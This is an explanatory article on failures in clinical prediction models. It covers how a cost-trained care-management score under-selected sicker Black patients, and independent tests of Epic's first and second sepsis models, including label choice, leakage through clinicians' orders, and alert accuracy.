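Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

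Comparing the two groups' average scores would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients' average was slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th for White patients. Black patients' scores should have been higher still, since they had an average of 1.9 active conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients.

### Right about cost, wrong about illness

The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race. Its outcome label, the quantity it learned to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Most of the industry used the same label. Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is appealing because it sums up many health needs in one number and many datasets already contain it in a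 clean form.

The model predicted cost well. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The problem arose because the link between cost and illness differed between Black and White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, health care spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients. It was still $1,144 lower when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if their care often came late.

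Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for patients in group A but only $1,500 for patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments.

| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost in group A | Yearly cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 8 | $16,000 | $12,000 |

Suppose a model predicts every patient's cost exactly, so its score is perfectly calibrated for cost. Of the 200 patients with a predicted cost of $12,000, 100 are from group A and have 6 conditions each, and 100 are from group B and have 8 each. A hospital that used the score to measure illness would estimate 7 conditions for each of these patients, the average at that score, which is one too many for group A and one too few for group B. If the program takes patients with a predicted cost of $12,000 or more, it accepts a group A patient with 6 conditions and leaves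 out a group B patient with 7, whose predicted cost is $10,500.

The model can produce this disparity without data on group membership, because last year's bills already reflect the difference in care. Better prediction would not help, since the predictions in the example are already perfect. Making the model readable might not help much either, since a graph showing that higher past spending raises the score would look sensible to most doctors.

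A model with less information might be better at identifying sicker patients. If the invented model used only the number of conditions, it would predict the same cost for any two patients with 8 conditions. Its cost predictions would be less accurate, but it would rank patients by illness. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tested this idea on data from the 2019 study. It trained simple and complex models to predict cost, then checked how well they identified patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It concludes that leaving out some predictors can improve both accuracy and equity when only a stand-in label is available.

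In their later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes, Obermeyer and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased whatever variables it uses. Dropping variables can reduce the bias, but a developer would need a direct measure of illness to know which ones to drop, and with that measure it would usually be simpler to change what the model predicts.

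### Why less was spent, and how many patients it affected

All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to two other causes. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work. Race also affects how patients and doctors deal with each other. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The 2019 study could not determine how much each cause contributed.

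To estimate how the gap in health affected selection, the researchers simulated a program without it. They swapped a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

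A better model would not necessarily select 46.5% Black patients, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no model can know in advance. The simulation also only moved Black patients in and White patients out, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off stayed there. The models the researchers later built give a more realistic idea of what a health system could achieve.

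### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the outcome label, and none used race. One predicted total cost, another predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays (which the researchers called avoidable cost), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions active that year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

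| Outcome label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients selected and captured about 40% more of the illness. The newly selected group accounted for a smaller share of total spending, but almost the same share of avoidable costs.

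The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then used the same predictors and training process to predict an index that combined health and cost, instead of cost alone. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and the paper describes a new version of the product as a future goal.

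*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) found the same pattern in models trained on a nationally representative survey rather than industry data, and simple statistical corrections reduced it considerably. However, the actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its own models for Medicare patients, which rely on diagnoses, and found no racial bias under a definition taken from the 2019 study. An independent test would carry more weight than a vendor's test of its own products.

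### Was the score ever meant to measure illness?

The 2019 paper did not name the product, but New York's insurance and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, according to Government Technology. They told the company to show that the software was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

Optum, the UnitedHealth business that sells Impact Pro, replied that the study had confirmed the model was good at predicting cost. According to *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* (Morse, 2019), the company called the researchers' conclusions "misleading" because cost was only one of many pieces of information that health systems should use. It said the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

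Optum was right that the model did what its designers intended, and the hospital shares responsibility for using a cost prediction to identify need. But Obermeyer and colleagues could test the appeal to doctors' judgment. The program enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under random selection. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised that share to 6.4%.

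These figures show that human review, as this hospital organised it, corrected very little of the problem. They do not isolate doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended. Doctors were never asked about patients below the 55th percentile, so any correction there would have depended on a doctor thinking of the program unprompted.

Total cost is a poor choice of label even for saving money, which was part of the program's purpose and gives the score a stronger defence. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers use cost as a stand-in for need, while others want to find expensive patients. But care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A manager who cared only about savings should therefore prefer the model trained on avoidable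 cost, which captured 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, and also selected more Black patients.

The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness, because it includes only conditions that someone has diagnosed. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that recorded diagnoses reflect doctors' judgement and patients' access to care as well as disease. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Other labels have similar problems. Researchers define sepsis, for example, in several ways.

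The program also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from a nurse's help, but some may be too ill for it to make much difference. Neither the label experiments nor the pneumonia models measured how much the care helps.

### Outcome labels and group calibration in recent scores

Several scores in use or in preparation no longer predict total cost. *The Population Risk Model Redesign Project Team* (UC Tech News, 2025) describes UCLA Health's model, which predicts preventable hospital admissions and emergency visits. California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) runs Medi-Cal, the state's insurance for people on low incomes. Its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) sets out ten models, five for adults and five for children. Some predict medical or psychiatric crises, some predict social problems such as unstable housing, and others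 predict that a patient will miss recommended care. A cost model rates a person who rarely sees a doctor as healthy, but the models that predict missed care can flag that person as high-risk. Missed care was one of the main reasons for a high-risk rating, particularly among adults. When DHCS published the document in July 2025, it had not yet decided whether health plans would have to use the scores.

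Developers can now compare labels before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, re-examined the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. A race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the label that minimised the bias. Developers still have to think of a better label and collect data on it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost reliably measures how much care people use.

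A better label does not guarantee good calibration in every group. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tested a care-management model at UC Davis Health in California, which predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits, on 114,311 patients. For unplanned admissions, it ranked Black and White patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.792 and 0.781. Yet 34% of the Black patients it flagged had an unplanned admission within a year, compared with 20% of the White patients it flagged. At equal scores, the model also underestimated Black patients' risk relative to White patients'.

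Black patients fared better than White patients on another measure, the share of patients with an unplanned admission whom the model had flagged in advance (51% against 39%). Both results are possible because Black patients had twice the admission rate (8.9% against 4.4%), so more of them scored above the threshold even though their scores were too low. Hispanic patients fared worse than White patients on both measures: 25% of those flagged had an admission, and the model flagged only 35% of those who had one. UC Davis kept its threshold, partly because outreach staff could not have handled more patients, but changed how staff collected data and contacted people.

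Similar gaps appear in scores that predict a purely medical outcome. The PREVENT equations estimate the risk of heart disease, and American blood-pressure guidelines from 2025 use them to determine who qualifies for treatment. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (2026) reports that the equations underestimate risk in Black patients and overestimate it in some Asian groups. The paper suggests that differences in deaths from other causes may explain this, but nobody has tested that explanation against the alternatives. In *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* (2026), one version of the model ranked risk slightly more accurately among Black patients than among White patients, with C-statistics of 0.87 and 0.84, but its calibration was poorest for Black patients.

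## The first Epic sepsis model: used in hundreds of hospitals before an independent test

The developers of the care-management score trained it on medical bills, and Epic Systems also relied on billing records when it built a model to warn hospitals of sepsis. Epic used the records to decide which past patients had had sepsis, and it dated each case from the moment a clinician acted on it. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals had the model. In June of that year researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent test and found the model much less accurate than Epic had reported.

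### Why hours matter

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, affects about 1.7 million American adults each year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a news item from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Common signs such as fever, a fast pulse and a low white blood cell count also occur in other illnesses, and no single test is enough to diagnose it. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors often can't be certain a patient has sepsis until afterwards.

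Each hour's delay in giving antibiotics and fluids can raise the risk of death, so a warning two hours before a doctor would have suspected sepsis could save the patient's life. A warning that comes two hours after the doctor has ordered antibiotics only interrupts her work.

### How the model worked

Epic's model is a penalised logistic regression. An ordinary logistic regression uses the weights that best fit the past patients. A penalised one subtracts a penalty for large weights from the measure of fit, so a variable gets a large weight only if the data strongly support it. This helps prevent overfitting, a likely problem in the pneumonia formula with 102 variables.

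Epic fitted the model's weights to data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The variables covered demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications. At Michigan, the software gave every inpatient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic advised hospitals to set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

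One test was published before the Michigan study, but one of its authors was an Epic employee. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) covered 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017 and counted a stay as sepsis if it had a billing code for sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals already used. At a threshold of 5, the model flagged 66% of the sepsis cases, and 44% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

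The 44% PPV was high partly because 18% of the stays had a sepsis code. In a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 20%. The paper also found that the score reached the threshold a median of 7 hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues noted that the model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain some of that delay.

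### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's academic health system between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

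The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 and guessing would score 0.5. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so the PPV was 12% and staff would have had to check about 8 patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases (67%). These figures assume that staff respond only to a patient's first alert. If they re-examined patients at every score above the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 checks to find one case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

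The model was also poorly calibrated. Bennett and colleagues had described its score as the estimated probability of sepsis, but at Michigan a doctor could not safely read a score of 20 as a 20% risk.

The researchers also compared the model with doctors' own recognition of sepsis, which they judged by whether patients received timely antibiotics. Of the patients the model missed, 60% still received antibiotics in time, according to Healthcare Innovation. The rough estimates below combine that figure with the counts in the 2021 paper.

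| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model raised no alert | about 1,030 | about 680 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,690 | about 860 | 2,552 |

Doctors treated about two thirds of the sepsis cases in time, twice the share that the model flagged. The alerts could have helped most with the roughly 860 patients who got antibiotics late, and the model flagged 183 of them, about one in five. To reach those 183, staff would have had to respond to alerts on 6,971 patients, or about 38 for each late-treated patient flagged.

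### Epic's objections

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold. It said this would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, which gives fewer false alarms. It also said the researchers had skipped the analysis and tuning that hospitals should do before they switch the model on.

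The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms, but it would have added to the 1,709 missed cases and left the AUROC of 0.63 unchanged. Refitting the weights to local patients could improve how the model ranks patients, and Epic made refitting possible in the second version.

A comparison with simpler scores suggests that raising the threshold also delays detection. Researchers examined 60,507 admissions to five hospitals in one American health system and measured how long each score took to turn positive, starting 15 minutes before the doctor's first relevant order for antibiotics or a blood culture. With the threshold at 8, the top of the recommended range, Epic's score took a median of 68 minutes. SIRS, a four-item checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing and white cells, took 7 minutes, and SOFA, which grades how well the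 organs are working, took 28. Epic's score separated septic patients from others best at that threshold, where its sensitivity and specificity averaged 0.79. But the researchers, quoted by EHRIntelligence, concluded that higher thresholds missed too many cases and lengthened the delay.

Epic's best argument was that the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that in live use it would probably have caught the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. This is a fair reading of a figure the researchers had presented as a weakness. Checking 38 patients for each late-treated case might be reasonable if each check is a two-minute look at the patient, but not if it involves blood tests and antibiotics. Either way, the benefit depends on whether staff still pay attention after dozens of false alarms, which the study did not measure.

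The two sides also counted different patients as septic. Singh said that Epic's definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, because doctors and hospitals bill differently. He did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained model on 198,494 encounters and found that its measured performance varied substantially with the definition. But the difference in definitions can't account for the whole gap in the Epic case. Bennett and colleagues, whose team included an Epic employee, also used billing codes, and their AUROC of 0.73 was also below the range that Epic reported.

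### A score that rises when the doctor is already worried

Epic said the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did, according to TechTarget. That is doubtful because the model included antibiotic orders among its predictors, and doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection.

Suppose a patient's temperature, pulse and blood tests give log-odds of −3.5, which is a risk of 2.9% and a score of 3. (These numbers are invented because Epic's weights are proprietary.) A doctor examines him, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. If the order adds 0.9, the log-odds rise to −2.6, the risk to 6.9% and the score to 7. The score is now above the threshold of 6, so the software alerts the doctor to the sepsis she has just ordered antibiotics for. A test that checks only whether the score passed 6 before the official time of onset would count this alert as a success.

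The weight on antibiotics is statistically sound, because patients on antibiotics develop sepsis more often than others. Removing it would probably lower the AUROC in an ordinary test. Epic's training label encouraged the same pattern because it dated onset from the clinician's intervention. Singh said Epic had therefore built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model could use treatment as a measure of the doctor's opinion because Epic's data recorded it, whereas the pneumonia data had no variable for treatment and the effect of treatment showed up under asthma.

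Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy came from the period after doctors began to act. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at threshold 6 | PPV at threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
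| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or blood cultures | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row the model does no better than chance. A PPV of 5% is about the same as the rate of sepsis among all patients, so an alert at that stage gave staff almost no information. The change matters for most sepsis cases, because in 85% of stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

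*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis. A model can therefore alert before a patient meets the definition, but still hours after a competent doctor would have started treatment.

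An AUROC below 0.5 is odd because it means that patients who later developed sepsis tended to have slightly lower scores than the others. The method probably explains part of this. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, so the researchers had only a few early scores for many of them. Patients without sepsis often stayed for days and had hundreds of chances to receive one high score. The record also contains less information for any model to use early in a stay.

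To allow for the missing data, the researchers built a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no orders. When they counted only scores from before the first order, the basic model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the basic model dropped by about 0.09 without using orders, only the remaining 0.06 of Epic's drop points to its use of doctors' actions. Kamran and colleagues offer the antibiotic predictors only as a hypothesis about the cause. Whatever the cause, before anyone at Michigan had acted, Epic's score did not identify the patients who would develop sepsis.

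### Why checking the timestamps is not enough

Developers routinely check for data leakage, which occurs when a model is trained or tested on information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. An antibiotic order passes this check because it is already in the record when the software calculates the score. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that such inputs need a separate test. The model may legitimately use them to rank patients whom doctors are already investigating, but it is a mistake to assume that it will rank patients just as well before anyone is worried, when the orders do not exist.

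Deleting the orders from the model would not fully solve the problem. A worried nurse measures blood pressure more often, so the frequency of the readings also reflects her concern. Yang and colleagues cite work on about 42.9 million hospitalisations, in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. They performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

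Their argument also affects how to read the 0.47, because the first order is only a stand-in for the moment a doctor suspects sepsis. A doctor may have been worried for an hour before ordering anything, and then even the strictest test includes some scores that reflect that worry. Or the first order may have been routine. Lactate was the first order in 47% of the septic stays at Michigan, and some hospitals use it for screening. When the order is routine, the test excludes scores from a period when nobody suspected sepsis and a warning could have helped. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test with several stand-ins. Kamran and colleagues had done so, and the AUROC was 0.61 before fluids, 0.55 before any treatment and 0.53 before blood cultures, all low, though some are worse than others.

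Before a hospital uses such a model, Yang and colleagues want to know whether the information that makes it accurate is available when staff most need help, and whether the model stays accurate when that information changes. External validation can leave both questions unanswered. If doctors at a second hospital order antibiotics in the same way as those at the first, a model that relies on those orders will pass there too.

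### Why results varied between hospitals

Michigan's result does not apply everywhere. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022 found that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports the researchers' explanation that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other conditions in patients who are already very sick. They suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. With only nine hospitals, the study can't separate these factors from one another or from differences in how staff work. Because PPV tends to fall where sepsis is rarer, ranking patients by risk more accurately at those hospitals may not mean fewer checks on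 patients without sepsis.

When four health systems moved to the second version of the model, they kept the first running silently. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that the first version's AUROC ranged widely, from 0.65 to 0.84. The top figure is slightly higher than any Epic had reported. The data included emergency visits, many of them only a few hours long. Patients who are well enough to go home the same day are easy to rank below those with sepsis, which tends to raise the AUROC. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 7% to 14% of the first version's alerts were correct.

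An early warning might help most in emergency departments, since many patients arrive with sepsis already developing. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, examined 145,885 visits to two public hospitals in Houston during 2023. The alert appeared in 7,183 of them. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of those visits (7.6%), and the researchers calculated a sensitivity of 14.7%. Over the whole hospital stay, the share of alerts associated with sepsis rose to 31.4% and sensitivity to 41.5%, but these figures include alerts that came too late. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the median lead time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts came after onset.

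In Houston, the score's alerts were right about three times as often as chance, since about 2.6% of patients picked at random would have developed sepsis in the six-hour window. But the alerts were live during the study, which complicates the comparison. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a blood culture and the patient's organ function had worsened. An alert could have prompted those orders and so helped to create the case it was then counted as predicting. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, even though a warning system is supposed to find them.

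Ostermayer and colleagues think the model performed poorly partly because their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, probably differed from those Epic used to build it. They may be right, but they did not report the alert's accuracy separately for each group.

### Buying a model on the vendor's figures

Kamran and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47 from the same model, hospital and patients by changing which scores they counted. Nothing in these studies suggests that Epic invented its figures, but a hospital that sees only "0.83" in a vendor's document can't tell which of these tests the number resembles. It needs to know who counted as septic, the point after which scores were no longer counted, and how sick the other patients were. It also needs to repeat the test on its own records, as Michigan did.

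Epic released the model in 2018, and 170 of its customers were using it by 2021, according to the AI Incident Database. The Michigan paper was the first published independent validation. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but a hospital cannot learn from the formula alone how well the model works on its own wards. Wong, Otles and colleagues complained that the spread of commercial models had left hospitals relying on confidential performance documents that no outside reviewer had checked.

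None of these studies measured whether the model harmed patients. A missed case in the Michigan data is a patient with sepsis who had no alert, and most of those patients still received antibiotics in time. The model could have caused harm if staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance, gave unnecessary antibiotics, or saw so many alerts that they began to ignore better warnings. It may also have helped some patients. When the 2024 results came out, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model under different workflows (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics. To find out whether the model helps or harms patients, researchers would have to compare those treated with and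 without the alerts.

Routine reporting would not have revealed harm either. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that nobody has to report centrally when faulty AI causes a patient to receive the wrong care. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, Epic said that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

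## The second Epic sepsis model: better ranking, many false alarms

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, so hospitals still running the original in August 2025 had been able to replace it for almost three years. Three research teams tested the second version and reported in 2026 that it ranked patients much better than the first version had in most independent tests, but that most of its alerts were still false.

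Wong and colleagues report that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, fewer than still used the first. Three months earlier, Epic had counted 78 organisations on the second version and 125 on the first, according to Dutta and colleagues.

### What Epic changed

The first version gave each variable one fixed weight, while the second uses gradient-boosted trees. The software fits a small decision tree to data from past patients, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this many times, adding up the results. Trees can capture combinations of variables, so a fast pulse might raise the predicted risk more in a patient whose blood pressure is also low. However, no single weight shows how much a variable matters. Epic's developers considered 900 variables and kept 66, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic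 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

Epic also changed the outcome label used to train the model from billing codes to Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Researchers take "suspected infection" to mean that a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated still doesn't count as a case.

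Hospitals can retrain the model on their own records. At Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, Epic set the model's structure and inputs. Staff there matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Hospitals that do this end up with different models under the same name. A good result at one hospital supports Epic's method, but is weaker evidence about the model another hospital will run.

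### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital stays, including emergency visits, at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, six Emory hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that treats many low-income patients. All four sites had tuned the second version to their own records and were using it for live alerts, while the first version ran without sending alerts, for comparison. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 stays (3.3%). To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

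| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians' first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
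| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At every site and threshold, the second version outperformed the first, whose AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.84. The comparison favours the second version somewhat, because the hospitals had tuned it, while the first version has fixed weights. But tuning can't explain the whole improvement, because the untuned second version had an AUROC of 0.86 per stay when Tuttle and colleagues tested it at three Boston-area hospitals. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time independent researchers broadly confirmed the company's figures.

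The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more than 40% of its cases with a threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have received more false alarms with a threshold of 14. Epic suggests starting at 25 and adjusting after a local test. The differences in the table are a good reason to do that test before staff see any alerts.

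A high AUROC did not guarantee a high PPV. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of the patients it flagged there had sepsis than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Short emergency visits raise the second version's AUROC, as they did the first's, and half of the stays at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less. Dutta and colleagues measured this effect at Mass General Brigham, where 68% of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. The AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. When the researchers judged each of the model's scores by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A ward manager can therefore expect an AUROC closer to 0.8 than to the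 0.92 at MetroHealth.

### Early cases, early warnings and patient groups

The 60% sensitivity leaves out some of the most urgent patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit until a complete blood count is available, because those scores are unstable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it gave a usable warning in about 42% of Michigan's cases. The same calculation gives 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at Oregon and 54% at Emory. Doctors may well recognise sepsis in many of the excluded patients on arrival, but hospitals can't rely on the model to identify them.

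At Michigan, the first version did no better than chance when judged only on scores from before doctors began to act. To see whether the second had the same weakness, Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90, which is strong evidence that the new model does more than detect doctors' suspicions.

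At Mass General Brigham, excluding predictions made after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nonetheless conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. They may be right, because the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate test. This suggests that the patients who remained in the test were sicker and more likely to have sepsis, and ranking is harder within such a group. But the drop in AUROC is substantial, and lactate was the order that most often came first in the earlier Michigan study.

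The warning times in the table cover only the cases the model caught. At Oregon, the median warning time was 10.3 hours, longer than the median time of 7.2 hours from arrival to sepsis. The model can't warn about patients before they arrive, so the cases it caught there must have been mainly those that developed later in the stay. In a quarter of the cases it caught at Oregon, it gave no warning before the clinicians' first order.

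Wong and colleagues also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that it varied mainly with how common sepsis was in each group, with no other major differences. However, the audit reported AUROCs and typical scores, which can be similar across groups even when the same score corresponds to a different risk in each, as at UC Davis.

Tuttle and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 25, the model caught 63% of sepsis cases among White patients and 60% among Black patients. Of the patients it flagged, 14% of White patients and 16% of Black patients had sepsis. Performance differed much more by age. Among patients over 69, the model caught 67% of cases but also flagged 32% of patients without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it raised few false alarms but caught only 19 of 54 cases (35%). Using a single threshold for all adults therefore produces many false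 alarms about older patients and misses most cases in young ones.

### Counting stays and counting readings

All the PPVs in the table count each hospital stay once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also checked how often sepsis followed within four hours of a score above the threshold. It followed only 2% to 4% of these scores. Staff would have had to check 69 of them at Michigan to find one case, 60 at Oregon, 43 at MetroHealth and 24 at Emory.

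A hypothetical ward shows how both sets of figures can be correct. Five patients each spend 24 hours above the threshold, producing 96 high scores per patient and 480 in total. One of them develops sepsis at the end of that period.

| What counts as a correct warning | Correct | Total | PPV | NNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient develops sepsis during the stay (counting patients) | 1 | 5 | 20% | 5 |
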